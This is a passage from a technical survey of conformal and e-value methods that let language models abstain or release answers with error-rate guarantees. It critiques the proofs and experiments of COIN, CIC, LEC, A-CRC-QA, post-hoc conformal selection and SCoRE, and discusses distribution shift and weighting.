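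Ties may explain how the procedure could work on TriviaQA. The score there depends on how ten repeated answers to a question group by meaning, so every question with ten matching answers gets the same top score. On the multiple-choice CommonsenseQA, the score came from the model's probabilities for the options, so such ties should be rare, yet COIN still released most of the right answers there. Its implementation section describes a simpler rule that takes the loosest cutoff whose bound is within the target. The experiments probably used that rule, which has the same flaw as the uncorrected search that certified an unsafe cutoff in 9.3% of draws.

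Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, propose a closely related method called CIC. Their main theorem is sound for independent data, because it fixes K cutoffs in advance and uses δ/K for each. They state it for exchangeable data, but the proof treats the answers as independent. Their algorithm instead tries every calibration score as a cutoff, uses the full δ each time and continues after failures. They call this fixed-sequence testing and justify it by claiming that the risk is nearly monotonic, but the proof doesn't apply unless testing stops at the first failure.

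It is hard to tell how much this matters in practice, because Dong and Shinnou report average error rates but not the number of draws in which the guarantee failed. Without that number, readers can't check whether the guarantee holds in 95% of draws, as it should. Most of the averages are below the target. For example, on CommonsenseQA with Qwen2.5-14B and a 10% target, the Clopper-Pearson version averaged 9.2% over 100 random splits.

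With Vicuna-13B and a 5% target, 86 of the 100 splits produced no cutoff. In the other 14, an average of 5.5% of the released answers were wrong. When most splits produce no cutoff, the ones that do probably have calibration answers that, by chance, look better than they should.

### LEC and its linear constraint

In LEC, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Wang and colleagues drop the confidence bound. They write the selective-risk target in the same linear form as Angelopoulos, with S equal to 1 if the system releases an answer and Z equal to 1 if the answer is both released and wrong:

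E[Z − αS] ≤ 0.

Because the constraint is linear, it can be checked with a sum over the calibration answers above a cutoff, in which each wrong answer adds 1 − α and each right one subtracts α. LEC's rule, described earlier, amounts to using the lowest cutoff at which this sum is −1 or less. At a 5% target, 20 right answers are enough if there are no mistakes, and each mistake requires 19 more right answers.

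The next table compares this with the confidence bounds, again for a 5% target and δ = 5%. The last column assumes that 400 calibration answers score above the cutoff.

| Rule | Answers needed if none is wrong | Wrong answers allowed among 400 |
|---|---|---|
| LEC | 20 | 19 |
| Clopper-Pearson, one cutoff | 59 | 12 |
| Clopper-Pearson, 101 cutoffs | 149 | 6 |
| Hoeffding, one cutoff | 600 | cannot certify |

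LEC therefore releases more answers than the Clopper-Pearson rule. Wang and colleagues tested eight language models on 8,000 TriviaQA questions, using half for calibration and averaging over 500 random splits. At a 5% target, LEC released 71.9% of the acceptable answers from Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 62.4% for the Clopper-Pearson rule. For OpenChat-3.5, the figures were 72.3% and 66.8%. The difference was negligible for Llama-3.1-70B, where both rules released more than 99% of the acceptable answers.

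These gains come partly from LEC's weaker guarantee. LEC is designed to keep the error rate within the target only on average over calibration sets, while the Clopper-Pearson rule is designed to do so for nearly every calibration set. Even a perfectly efficient method with the stronger guarantee would have to release fewer answers.

LEC can also pass a question to a second model when the first model's uncertainty is too high, and a single calibration sets both cutoffs. On CommonsenseQA with a 5% error target, Qwen2.5-3B alone released 20.3% of its answers, Llama-3.1-8B alone released 33.4%, and the two combined released 33.9%. The main benefit of combining them is that the smaller model supplied about half of the released answers, which should save computation.

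### Where the proof of LEC breaks

In the earlier example with two calibration answers and a 50% target, LEC releases the new answer with probability 0.01, and a released answer is wrong with probability 0.9. This contradicts LEC's Theorem 3.1, and the same example shows where the proof is mistaken.

The proof in the paper's appendix needs E[Z − αS] for the new answer to be zero or less. Its actual value is 0.01 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.004. The proof goes wrong when it replaces this quantity with the average over all three answers, on the grounds that they are exchangeable. When LEC releases anything, the two calibration answers contribute −1 together, so the average is

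(0.01 × (−1) + 0.004)/3 = −0.002.

The proof thus treats 0.004 and −0.002 as equal. Whenever LEC releases an answer in this example, both calibration answers must be right, but the new answer is still as likely to be wrong as before. The ICML version contains both the theorem and this step.

The theorem still fails with a larger calibration set. Suppose the target is 5%, the score is unrelated to correctness and the model is wrong 10% of the time. In 12% of calibration draws, the 20 highest-scoring answers are all correct, which lets LEC find a cutoff. Every answer released in those draws still has a 10% chance of being wrong.

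Wang and colleagues report an average error of 4.97% against a 5% target with OpenChat-3.5 on CommonsenseQA. LEC may therefore be a reasonable approximate method when the score is informative and the calibration set has thousands of answers.

### A claim about the limit only

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (August 2026) also points out that the standard theorem for conformal risk control doesn't cover LEC, because LEC's loss can rise or fall as the cutoff changes. The paper proposes a variant, A-CRC-QA, which also requires the constraint to hold at every stricter cutoff. The paper claims only that selective risk is at or below the target in the limit of infinite calibration data.

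The claim also assumes that the probability of releasing an answer doesn't shrink to zero as the calibration set grows, which excludes cases like the useless score above. The paper correctly warns against presenting its result as a finite-sample guarantee.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CoQA and the medical questions in MedMCQA. The table gives the range over the four combinations of model and dataset at a target error rate of 15%. The last column is the share of 100 random splits in which the test error rate exceeded 15%.

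| Rule | Answers released | Average error rate | Splits over target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 35–55% | 11.6–12.6% | 1–3% |
| A-CRC-QA | 43–62% | 13.7–14.5% | 7–14% |
| LEC | 46–65% | 14.5–14.8% | 18–27% |

The pattern is plausible, since a rule that controls only the average should exceed the target fairly often. The numbers are weak evidence, for two reasons.

The published rule for A-CRC-QA would release no answers unless many tied for the top score. The rule adds a safety correction to a running total and requires the sum to be zero or less at every step. With 1,000 calibration answers and a 15% target, the correction is about 0.00085, but the first right answer lowers the total by only 0.00015. The requirement therefore fails at the first answer, so the reported results must come from a different rule.

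Second, two nearly identical rules gave very different results. Without the requirement about stricter cutoffs, A-CRC-QA differs from LEC by about one correct calibration answer. Yet on CoQA, this version exceeded the target in 65% of splits, while LEC did so in about 26%.

### Retained answers compared with conformal selection

Methods that fix the cutoff in advance let the system decide on each answer as it arrives, whereas conformal selection has to wait for a batch. It is less clear whether these methods also release more answers than conformal selection.

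There is little reason to expect LEC and conformal selection to differ when the calibration set and the batch are both large. Both methods add one to the number of wrong calibration answers above the cutoff. LEC then divides by the number of calibration answers above the cutoff, while conformal selection divides by the number of new answers above it, rescaled to the size of the calibration set. Suppose 400 of 1,000 calibration answers score above a cutoff and 19 of them are wrong. LEC's estimate is 20/400, or 5%. If 200 of 500 new answers score above the same cutoff, conformal selection's estimate is (500/1,001) × 20/200, or about 5%.

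Conformal Alignment and Conformal Labeling don't use upper confidence bounds, but Wang and colleagues group them with methods they call "often overly conservative" for using such bounds. The LEC experiments include neither method, and the papers on CIC and A-CRC-QA also leave out methods that control the FDR.

COIN reports a direct comparison with Conformal Alignment. On CommonsenseQA with Qwen2.5-14B and a 15% target, COIN's power with the Clopper-Pearson bound was 85%, 36 percentage points higher than Conformal Alignment's. On TriviaQA, the gap reached 40 points at a 19% target.

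The scoring explains at least part of this. Wang and colleagues averaged power over 100 trials but recorded it as zero in any trial whose test error rate exceeded the target. Conformal Alignment controls the average error, so with large samples its error rate should slightly exceed the target in roughly half of the trials. If it released 98% of the acceptable answers in every trial but its power was recorded as zero in half of the trials, its average power would be 49%, the figure in the CommonsenseQA comparison.

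The penalty can strongly distort power, as COIN's results show. With Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA and a 25% target, the Hoeffding version scored 92% and the Clopper-Pearson version 79%. The Hoeffding bound is never lower than the Clopper-Pearson bound, so any cutoff that passes with Hoeffding also passes with Clopper-Pearson. The Hoeffding version therefore can't release more answers from the same data, and its higher score must come from having fewer trials set to zero.

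The penalty would be fair if the user wanted to stay within the target in almost every trial, but Conformal Alignment doesn't guarantee this. Comparing how many answers each method retains would require the unpenalised power, along with the average error rate and the share of trials over the target. COIN doesn't report the unpenalised power, so its 36-point gap isn't evidence that conformal selection withholds more correct answers.

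## Single batches, targets chosen afterwards and errors of unequal harm

A method that keeps the FDR at 10% can still have more than 10% wrong answers among those it releases in nearly half of all batches, which is why COIN's scoring rule penalised Conformal Alignment heavily. How far a batch goes over 10% depends on how many answers the system releases and on its calibration set.

### How much one batch can vary

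Suppose the cutoff is exactly right, so that each released answer is wrong with probability 10%, independently of the others. The share of wrong answers still varies from batch to batch.

| Answers released | Chance that over 10% are wrong | Over 15% | Over 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32% | 13% | 4% |
| 200 | 44% | 1% | almost never |

The larger release goes over the target more often, but rarely by much.

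In practice the cutoff also varies, because it depends on which questions ended up in the calibration set. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, work out how much variation this adds. Take a p-value cutoff t that is a multiple of 1/(n + 1), and consider the share of a batch that is both wrong and at or below the cutoff. With the clipped score, and unless the calibration set has very few wrong answers, the variance of this share is

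t(1 − t) × [1/m + (1 − 1/m)/(n + 2)].

The 1/m term shrinks as the batch grows, but the other term depends almost entirely on n, the size of the calibration set. With 99 calibration answers, a batch of 500 and a cutoff of 0.05, the system should let through 25 wrong answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 12. If the p-values were independent, the standard deviation would be about 5.

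The calibration set's contribution carries over to the next batch. If two batches of size m share a calibration set, the formula implies a correlation of m/(m + n + 1) between their numbers of wrong answers below the cutoff. In the example this is 500/600, or 0.83. With 999 calibration answers it would be 0.33.

Averaging over many batches that share a calibration set therefore reduces the variation only slightly. The standard deviation of the share is 2.4 percentage points for a single batch and 2.2 points for the average of ten batches. If each of the ten batches had its own calibration set, it would be 0.75 points.

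### Bounds that hold for the batch at hand

Song, Candès and Jin replace the average with a probability statement about a single batch. They use the ideal p-value p*, which is based on an answer's true grade. Because p* depends only on ranks, its distribution is known. A wrong answer with p ≤ t also has p* ≤ t, so the number of wrong answers released is at most the number of new answers with p* ≤ t.

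For a single cutoff chosen in advance, the rank distribution directly bounds the number of wrong answers that pass. With 99 calibration answers and 500 new ones, at most 41 wrong answers have p ≤ 0.05, with probability at least 90%. If 250 new answers pass this cutoff, the Benjamini-Hochberg estimate is 25 errors, or 10% of the release, but the 90% bound is 41 errors, or 16%.

At a cutoff of 0.02, the corresponding bound is 20 wrong answers. If 200 new answers pass, the user can be 90% confident that at most 10% of them are wrong. In this example, requiring that confidence instead of an average error rate of 10% means that 50 fewer answers pass.

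A user who compares many cutoffs and keeps the most attractive one needs a bound that holds at all of them together. Song and colleagues obtain one by simulation:

1. Draw n + m random numbers between 0 and 1. Treat n of them as calibration scores and m as new scores, and compute the m p-values.
2. At each cutoff t, find the share of these p-values at or below t. On average it equals t. Record the largest excess over t, measured in units of √(t(1 − t)), for cutoffs between 0.01 and 0.99.
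3. Repeat this many times and find a value T that the largest excess stays within with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Set G(t) = t + T√(t(1 − t)), up to a maximum of 1. Below 0.01, use G(0.01), and above 0.99, use 1.

The bound on the FDP at cutoff t is then m × G(t) divided by the number of answers released. The Benjamini-Hochberg estimate has the same form, with t in place of G(t). The simulation can use random numbers instead of real scores and grades, because random numbers have the same rank distribution as any exchangeable scores without ties.

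An earlier bound by Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain adds the same constant to t at every cutoff. That constant is larger than necessary at small cutoffs, where the true counts vary least and most selection takes place. The factor √(t(1 − t)) makes the new bound tighter there.

Song and colleagues also use a simple counting argument, which they present for outlier detection but also applies to answers. If 50 released answers include at most five wrong ones, releasing ten more makes at most 15 wrong. A good bound at a strict cutoff can therefore improve a poor bound at a looser cutoff.

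The test used 30,060 pairs of drugs and protein targets, with 20% for training, 20% for calibration and 60% for testing. The aim was to find pairs that bind strongly. At a confidence level of 90%, the bound stayed above the actual false discovery proportion (FDP) at every cutoff in 92 of 100 runs.

In another test, a hypothetical analyst started with a 5% target and raised it five percentage points at a time until the procedure selected at least 5% of the pairs. The final target often understated the true FDP, while the simultaneous bound consistently stayed above it. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is conservative at any single cutoff, including the one the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure picks. A user who has already settled on one cutoff gets a looser bound because it also covers all the others.

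### Why the target has to come first

The FDR guarantee assumes a target fixed before anyone sees the data. If a model gets every question wrong, the system releases at least one answer in 5% of draws at a 5% target and in 10% of draws at a 10% target. Suppose a user tries 5% first and moves to 10% if the system releases nothing.

The user now releases answers labelled "5%" in 5% of draws and answers labelled "10%" in another 5%. All the released answers are wrong, so the FDP is 20 times the label in the first group and 10 times the label in the second. Averaged over all draws, the ratio of FDP to label is 0.05 × 20 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5, compared with 1 if either target had been fixed in advance.

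The ratio gets worse when the user has more freedom to choose the target. In a batch of one, the user could declare the answer's p-value as the target, since that is the lowest target that lets the answer through. With 99 calibration answers and a model that is always wrong, the ratio then averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2, and this average grows without limit as the calibration set grows. Zhu and Simeone trace the failure to the fact that the average of 1/p is infinite when p is uniform between 0 and 1.

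### E-values and the e-BH procedure

An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose average is at most one if the null hypothesis is true. A large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis, because under the null hypothesis it reaches 20 or more at most one time in 20. In selection, the hypothesis is itself random. The e-value must therefore average at most one when it is counted as zero for every acceptable answer.

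The e-BH procedure, which Wang and Ramdas introduced in 2022, is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for e-values. It sorts the e-values of the m new answers from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which the kth e-value is at least m/(αk). It then releases the top k answers. The table shows the six largest e-values in a batch of ten.

| Rank k | e-value | Needed at a 20% target | Estimated FDP if k are released |
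|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 33% |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 25% |
| 3 | 18 | 16.7 | 19% |
| 4 | 13 | 12.5 | 19% |
| 5 | 11 | 10 | 18% |
| 6 | 3 | 8.3 | 56% |

At a 20% target, the system releases five answers. The last column gives m/(k × e-value), the lowest target at which the kth e-value would be large enough.

The proof of FDR control takes only a few lines. If the system releases R answers, each of them has an e-value e of at least m/(αR), so 1/R is at most αe/m. Each wrong answer adds 1/R to the FDP. Therefore

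FDP ≤ (α/m) × (sum of the e-values of all wrong answers in the batch).

Each of the m answers contributes at most one to the sum on average, so the FDR is at most α. Unlike the proof for p-values, this one requires no assumption about how the e-values depend on each other.

Dividing both sides by α shows why e-values let the user choose the target late. The right-hand side becomes the sum of the wrong answers' e-values divided by m, which doesn't depend on α. This bound limits the ratio of FDP to α for every α at once, so the ratio averages at most one even if the user picks α after studying the whole table.

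### Post-hoc conformal selection

In April 2026, Zhu and Simeone used this property in a method called post-hoc conformal selection. It needs an e-value that doesn't depend on a target. They give each answer a non-negative score S and define

e = (n + 1) × S(new) / (sum of S over the calibration set + S(new)).

The score S of a wrong answer with confidence μ is the odds μ/(1 − μ) raised to a power γ. An acceptable calibration answer has a score of 0.000001. The new answer gets the score it would have if it were wrong.

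Suppose γ is 1, there are 99 calibration answers, and the odds of the wrong ones add up to 24. A new answer with a confidence of 0.96 also has odds of 24, so its e-value is 100 × 24/48 = 50. If we could use the new answer's true score, the 100 answers' shares of the total score would add up to one. By exchangeability, the new answer's share would average 1/100, so its e-value would average one. When the answer is wrong, the score used is the true score, so the requirement holds.

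For every k, the method lists the top k answers and their estimated FDP. The user then picks from this list using any utility that rewards a larger release and a smaller estimate. For example, a hospital with room for 50 automated reports could choose the release with the lowest estimate among those of at least 50.

The guarantee is that the ratio of the true FDP to the declared level averages at most one. The FDR can still exceed the average declared level. Suppose two kinds of batch are equally likely. In one, the declared level is 10% and no released answer is wrong. In the other, the declared level is 50% and every released answer is wrong. The ratios are 0 and 2, which average one, but the FDR is 50% and the declared levels average 30%.

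Zhu and Simeone say that the average declared level is approximately an upper bound on the FDR. Their derivation drops a term that grows with the covariance between the FDP and the declared level, so the approximation is good only when the declared level varies little between batches.

The theorem also needs a small correction, because the method reports any estimate above 100% as 100% and the proof doesn't cover those releases. Suppose one calibration answer and one new answer are always wrong and have scores of 1 and 3 in random order. The new answer's e-value is then 0.5 or 1.5, which gives an estimate of 200% or 67% and a declared level of 100% or 67%. If the user's utility favours a release in both cases, the ratio of actual error to declared level is 1 or 1.5. Its average is 1.25, which exceeds the guaranteed limit of 1. Ruling out releases with an estimate above 100% restores the guarantee.

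The experiments used simulated data and three real datasets, none of them involving language models. The real tasks were predicting which of 215 students found jobs, which molecules smell of musk, and which sensor readings from a space shuttle were abnormal. Zhu and Simeone compared their method with three alternatives:

- Declaring the Benjamini-Hochberg target after looking at the data gave an average ratio above one, as the theory predicts.
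- Choosing the target on half of the calibration data and selecting with the other half kept the ratio below one. But on the shuttle data it often selected less than the required 10% of the batch.
- The simultaneous bound of Song and colleagues, at 90% confidence, also kept the ratio below one but overstated the errors by more.

The new method's ratio was the closest to one, and it met the size requirement in every run. In individual runs, the true FDP sometimes exceeded the declared level. That doesn't contradict the guarantee, but the simultaneous bound would be a better choice for someone who needs protection in a single batch, despite its drawbacks.

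γ should be chosen with some caution. The main tests on real data used γ = 50, which gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.96 a score more than 100,000 times that of one with 0.95. A new answer then has an e-value close to n + 1 if it scores clearly above every wrong calibration answer, and close to zero if it scores clearly below the highest-scoring one. This leaves fewer useful options to choose from. The developer also has to choose γ without using the calibration grades, for the same reason that the confidence score can't depend on them.

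### Errors of unequal harm

All these methods count a wrong answer as one error, whether it misspells a name or gets a drug dose wrong. Suppose a system releases 100 X-ray reports, ten of which are wrong, and each error's harm is scored from 0 to 1. If eight of the errors score 0.1 and two score 1, the FDP is 10% and the average harm per report is 0.028. If all ten score 1, the FDP is still 10%, but the average harm is 0.1.

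SCoRE, which Bai and Jin published in March 2026, controls harm directly. The developer chooses a harm function L that takes values from 0 to 1 and can be computed once the reference is available. SCoRE limits either the average harm per released answer or the total harm in a batch. Bai and Jin call the first quantity selective deployment risk and define it like the FDR, with harm in place of the count of errors.

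P-values suit questions about how often an event happens, but harm that varies in degree is measured by its average. Bai and Jin therefore use a risk-adjusted e-value, a non-negative statistic E for which the average of L × E is at most one, where L is the harm. A large E is evidence that L is small, because the two can't both be large very often.

The e-BH proof carries over with one change. Each released answer adds L/R to the average harm, and since its E is at least m/(αR), this is at most αLE/m. Summing over the m answers and taking the expectation bounds the expected average harm by α.

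### Building the e-value

To construct E, the system first predicts the harm of each answer and lets an answer pass if the prediction is at or below some cutoff. If the harm ℓ of the new answer were known, E would be zero for an answer that doesn't pass and otherwise

E = (n + 1) / (total harm of the calibration answers that pass + ℓ).

Multiplying by ℓ gives n + 1 times the new answer's share of all the harm that passes. By exchangeability, that share averages at most 1/(n + 1), so the product averages at most one. Since ℓ is unknown, SCoRE computes E for every possible ℓ from 0 to 1 and keeps the smallest value. The cutoff is the loosest one at which an estimate of the average harm stays within a level γ that the developer fixes beforehand:

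m/(n + 1) × (total calibration harm that passes + ℓ) / (1 + number of other new answers that pass).

Suppose there are 99 calibration answers and 100 new ones, and both γ and the target are 10%. With ℓ = 1, the cutoff lets 40 new answers pass, along with calibration answers whose harms total 2.9. The estimate is 3.9/40, just under 10%, and E is 100/3.9, or about 25.6. The e-BH procedure requires E to be at least 100/(0.1 × 40) = 25, so it would release all 40.

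The search over ℓ can prevent this. With ℓ = 0, the cutoff might loosen slightly, so that 41 new answers pass and the calibration harm totals 4.1. E then falls to 24.4, just below 25, so the system releases nothing.

To remedy this, Bai and Jin divide all the e-values by a single random number between 0 and 1, which can only raise them. They prove that the average harm stays within the target. In the example, the system would release the 40 answers for about 98% of draws of the random number. In simulations with 1,000 calibration units and batches of 100, the version without the random number left part of the allowed harm unused, while the randomised version came close to the target.

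If harm can only be 0 or 1, SCoRE does not need to search over ℓ. An acceptable answer has zero harm regardless of its e-value, so only ℓ = 1 matters. Using only ℓ = 1, with γ equal to α, SCoRE releases exactly the same answers as conformal selection. With the full search, it never releases more answers than conformal selection.

Zhu and Simeone prove that their post-hoc guarantee also holds for risk-adjusted e-values. However, SCoRE's e-values are poorly suited to this use because they are built around a fixed level γ. A user who changes the target afterwards keeps the guarantee but has few alternative releases to choose from.

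### A limit on total harm

For total harm, SCoRE releases an answer whenever its e-value is at least 1/α. The harm of a released answer is then at most α × L × E, which averages at most α. Over m questions, the expected total harm is at most αm. The e-value for this purpose uses a slightly different cutoff, and with γ equal to α the rule simplifies to releasing an answer if

(1 + total harm of calibration answers with predicted harm no higher than the new one's) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

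When each harm is either 0 or 1, the left-hand side is the conformal p-value, so the rule for a single answer is the ordinary test of whether p ≤ α.

Suppose there are 99 calibration answers, and those that look at least as safe as the new one caused a total harm of 3.5. The left-hand side is then 4.5/100, so the system releases the new answer at a level of 5%. In a batch of 500, this level limits expected total harm to 25, as much as 25 worst-case errors would cause. Like a limit on the number of wrong answers, this limit stays the same when the system releases fewer answers.

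The two guarantees also require different rankings if some answers are more valuable than others. To get the most value for a given total harm, a system should release answers in order of expected harm divided by value. For a given average harm, it should first subtract the target α from the expected harm, because releasing an answer with less harm than α allows the system to release others with more.

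### The radiology experiment

Bai and Jin tested SCoRE on chest X-ray reports from the model used in the Conformal Alignment experiments. They measured harm as a weighted sum of false positives and false negatives over the 14 CheXbert findings, rescaled to between 0 and 1, instead of using the earlier pass-or-fail grade.

They sampled 600 reports and used 100 to tune the features that measure the model's uncertainty. In each of 100 runs, they split the other 500 at random into 200 for training, 100 for calibration and 200 for testing. Random forests predicted the harm of each report from 12 features.

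Both the average harm per released report and the harm per test report stayed close to their targets on average. For average harm per released report, the randomised versions came closer to the target than the plain version and collected slightly more value. The plain version released almost as many reports and caused less harm. Ranking by value as well as harm made no noticeable difference, probably because it hardly changed the order of the reports.

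These results show that the method can work with only 300 graded reports for training and calibration, but the small calibration set limits it. As in conformal selection, a release has a minimum size. At a target of 10% of the maximum harm, the plain version must release at least 20 of the 200 reports or none. The harm measure also ignores findings outside CheXbert's 14 categories.

The maximum on the harm scale also affects how many calibration answers SCoRE needs, because SCoRE adds that maximum to the calibration total to allow for the new answer. Suppose a developer sets the maximum at 100 times the harm of a typical error, to leave room for a fatal mistake. With 99 calibration answers, the system can release anything only if the limit on total harm is at least one typical error per question, which would permit a typical error in every answer. Lowering the limit to one typical error per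 20 questions would require at least 1,999 calibration answers.

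## New questions that differ from the calibration set or arrive one by one

Because grading a calibration set takes time, a developer may still be using an old one when the questions or the model change. The proof of FDR control requires new answers to be exchangeable with the calibration answers. Some violations of this requirement are harmless, but others can push the FDR far above its target.

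### Harder questions

Suppose a developer has 999 calibration answers, a batch of 500 new questions and an FDR target of 10%. At a confidence cutoff of 0.8, 400 calibration answers pass, 39 of them wrong, along with 200 new answers. The estimated FDR is 500/1,000 × 40/200 = 10%. If no lower cutoff meets the target, the system releases those 200 answers. When the new questions resemble the calibration questions, about 20 of the 200 are wrong.

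Now suppose the new questions are harder in a way that the confidence score misses. The scores look the same, but the error rate above the cutoff doubles from 9.75% to 19.5%. The system still releases 200 answers, and about 39 of them are wrong. The realised FDR is almost twice the target, and the system cannot detect this because it has no grades for the new answers.

If the scores change as well, the cutoff may adjust, but not always in the right direction. If the model gives the harder questions lower scores and only 120 answers pass, the estimate rises to 20/120, or 17%, and the system needs a stricter cutoff. If the model is overconfident and 300 answers pass, the estimate falls to 6.7%, and the system may lower its cutoff even though more of its answers are wrong.

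Choi works out the worst case when wrong answers become more common but score as they did before. With a large calibration set, the FDR can approach the target multiplied by the ratio of the new error rate to the old one, provided the old rate was above the target. For example, if the model was wrong on 20% of the calibration questions and is wrong on 80% of the new ones, the FDR can reach almost 40% with a 10% target. If wrong answers score as before and are no more common than in the calibration population, the FDR stays within the target.

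The guarantee is much more fragile when new wrong answers score higher than those in the calibration set. Choi gives an example with 999 wrong calibration answers, a 10% FDR target and a batch of 2,000 new answers, about 80% of them wrong. The procedure ranks new answers against the wrong calibration answers only, so it must release at least 20 answers or none. If 1.5% of the new wrong answers score above every calibration answer, the batch contains at least 20 of them 82% of the time. The right answers all score too low for release, so the FDR is at least 82%. Real scores should rarely be this bad, but a topic on which the model is confidently wrong could have a similar effect.

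*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a shift in the mix of questions towards hard ones. For a Qwen model, a guarantee that averages over all questions had a violation rate of 47%. The test was partly circular, because the same score decided which questions to answer and which ones counted as hard. When a different model's score defined difficulty, the violation rate fell to 31% for Qwen, but stayed the same or rose for Llama and Gemma models.

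The same paper tested a separate cutoff for each combination of subject and difficulty. In one comparison, this reduced the violation rate from 11% to zero, but the share of questions answered fell from 85% to 48%.

### Updated models and users who adapt

The proof no longer applies after a model update, even if the questions stay the same, because the calibration grades are for the old model's answers. To fix this, the developer can run the new model on the calibration questions and grade its answers. Grading is cheap with an automatic criterion but expensive with human graders. This fix doesn't work if the new model was trained on the calibration questions, since it would probably make fewer mistakes on them than on new ones.

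The proof also does not apply when users adapt to the system. Suppose a user rewords a question until the system releases an answer. The final wording depends on the system's earlier decisions, which depended on the calibration set, so the question is no longer exchangeable with the calibration questions. The user may have unintentionally selected a wording that produces a wrong answer with high confidence.

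*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) drops exchangeability and treats the user as an adversary who can choose each question based on what happened before. The system draws an abstention rule at random, then uses thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback to update the probabilities of the rules. The error measure is the share of wrong answers among those given in the actual stream, rather than an average over similar batches.

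### Several questions from one document

Questions about the same document may all be easy or all be hard. Lee and Ren (2025) study such grouped data in *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values*. They assume that reordering whole groups, or the items within a group, leaves the joint distribution unchanged. In this setting each document is a group, and swapping single questions between documents may change the distribution.

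The system can still easily compute a valid p-value for one answer. It picks one question at random from each of K calibration documents and ranks the new answer against the answers to those K questions. But the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can fail to control the false discovery rate, because the p-values within a document need not rise and fall together.

For example, suppose every answer is wrong, each document has two questions, the calibration set is very large and the target is 10%. The batch consists of one new document, which can be of three kinds:

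- In 10% of documents, one answer scores in the top 5% of all answers and the other is outside the top 10%.
- In 5% of documents, both answers are in the top 10% but outside the top 5%.
- In the other 85%, neither answer is in the top 10%.

The procedure releases one answer if its p-value is at most 0.05, or both if both p-values are at most 0.10. It therefore releases something in 15% of draws. Every answer it releases is wrong, so the FDR is 15%.

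Lee and Ren fix this with e-values. For each new document, the system estimates the FDR without counting that document's own answers among the releases, then finds the loosest cutoff that keeps the estimate within a preset level. An answer that passes this cutoff gets an e-value of (K + 1)/(1 + W), where W is the number of wrong sampled calibration answers that also pass. Any other answer gets zero. Applying the e-BH procedure to these e-values controls the FDR however the answers within a document depend on each other.

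Because this version uses one random question per document, its result depends on which questions are drawn. A second version uses every calibration question and weights each by one over the number of questions in its document. Its result is more stable, but it had lower power in simulations.

In both versions, the number of documents matters more than the number of questions. If a developer grades 1,000 questions from 20 documents, no e-value can exceed 21. With a 10% target, the system must then release either nothing or at least 48% of the batch. Tests that split CoQA's questions at random don't reveal this problem, because questions about the same passage can end up on both sides of the split.

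### Weighting the calibration answers

If the mix of questions has changed in a known way, a developer can correct for it. In *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès (2023) weight each calibration answer by a density ratio, which is its kind of question's share of the new questions divided by that kind's share of the calibration population. If half the calibration questions were hard and 80% of the new ones are, an answer to a hard question has a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and an answer to an easy one has 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

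With the clipped score and no ties, the weighted conformal p-value is

p = (w + total weight of wrong calibration answers scoring higher) / (w + total weight of all calibration answers),

where w is the new question's own weight. Suppose there are 50 easy and 50 hard calibration questions, and eight wrong answers, six of them to hard questions, score higher than a new answer to a hard question. The eight have a total weight of 6 × 1.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 10.4, so the p-value is 12/101.6, or about 0.12. Without weights it would be 9/101, or about 0.09.

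With the right weights, each p-value keeps its joint guarantee, but the p-values may lose the positive dependence that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure relies on. When the weights are equal, one small p-value suggests that few wrong calibration answers score highly, which makes the other p-values small too. If the weights are unequal, a small p-value may instead result from the particular weights in the calibration set, and these can make other p-values larger. Jin and Candès construct a case in which the positive dependence fails, so the ordinary procedure has no proof of FDR control at finite sample sizes. They prove that it controls the FDR in the limit as the calibration set grows, if the weights are bounded, and it kept the FDR within the target in all their experiments.

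Their own procedure, weighted conformalized selection, controls the FDR at any sample size when the data are independent and the weights are known. For each new answer j, it takes three steps:

1. It treats answer j as a wrong calibration answer and recomputes the p-values of the other new answers.
2. It sets answer j's own p-value to zero, runs the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and records the number of answers selected, Rⱼ.
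3. It keeps answer j if its weighted p-value is at most αRⱼ/m.

The kept answers may have different values of Rⱼ, so the procedure prunes them. It finds the largest r for which at least r of the kept answers have Rⱼ ≤ r, and releases those answers. If three answers have values of 2, 3 and 5, no r meets this condition and the system releases nothing. A randomised version first multiplies the values by a random number between 0 and 1. If that number is 0.5, the values become 1, 1.5 and 2.5, and the system releases all three answers.

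Jin and Candès tested the procedure on the HIV data, using a calibration set that over-represented compounds their network rated as promising. The FDR stayed within targets of 10%, 20% and 50%, apart from random fluctuation. The test was favourable because they had designed the bias themselves and so knew the exact weights.

### The cost of estimated weights

A developer usually has to estimate the weights. One way is to train a classifier to tell new questions from old ones, which requires no grades. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of both and gives a question an 80% chance of being new, the estimated weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

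Let γ be the largest factor by which an estimated weight is too high or too low across all possible questions. If the developer estimates the weights on separate data, Jin and Candès prove that the FDR is at most about αγ² when the batch is large. With a target α of 10%, this bound is 14.4% if γ is 1.2 and 40% if γ is 2. The actual FDR may be much lower. But γ depends on the worst estimate, so the bound may be of little use for free text, where many kinds of question are rare.

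Weighting also makes the calibration set effectively smaller. Suppose only ten of 1,000 calibration questions are medical, but all the new ones are. Each medical question gets a weight of 100 and the others get zero. The smallest possible p-value is 100/1,100, or 1/11, as if the calibration set contained only ten answers. If the calibration population had no medical questions, weighting could not help. Bai and Jin also extend SCoRE to handle changes in the mix of questions.

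### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting assumes that only the mix of questions has changed and that the model still gets similar questions wrong as often as before. This fails if, for example, a change in the law makes the model's old answers wrong. In the example where the error rate doubled, the questions and scores may look the same as before. If they do, every weight is 1 and weighting does not reduce the number of answers released.

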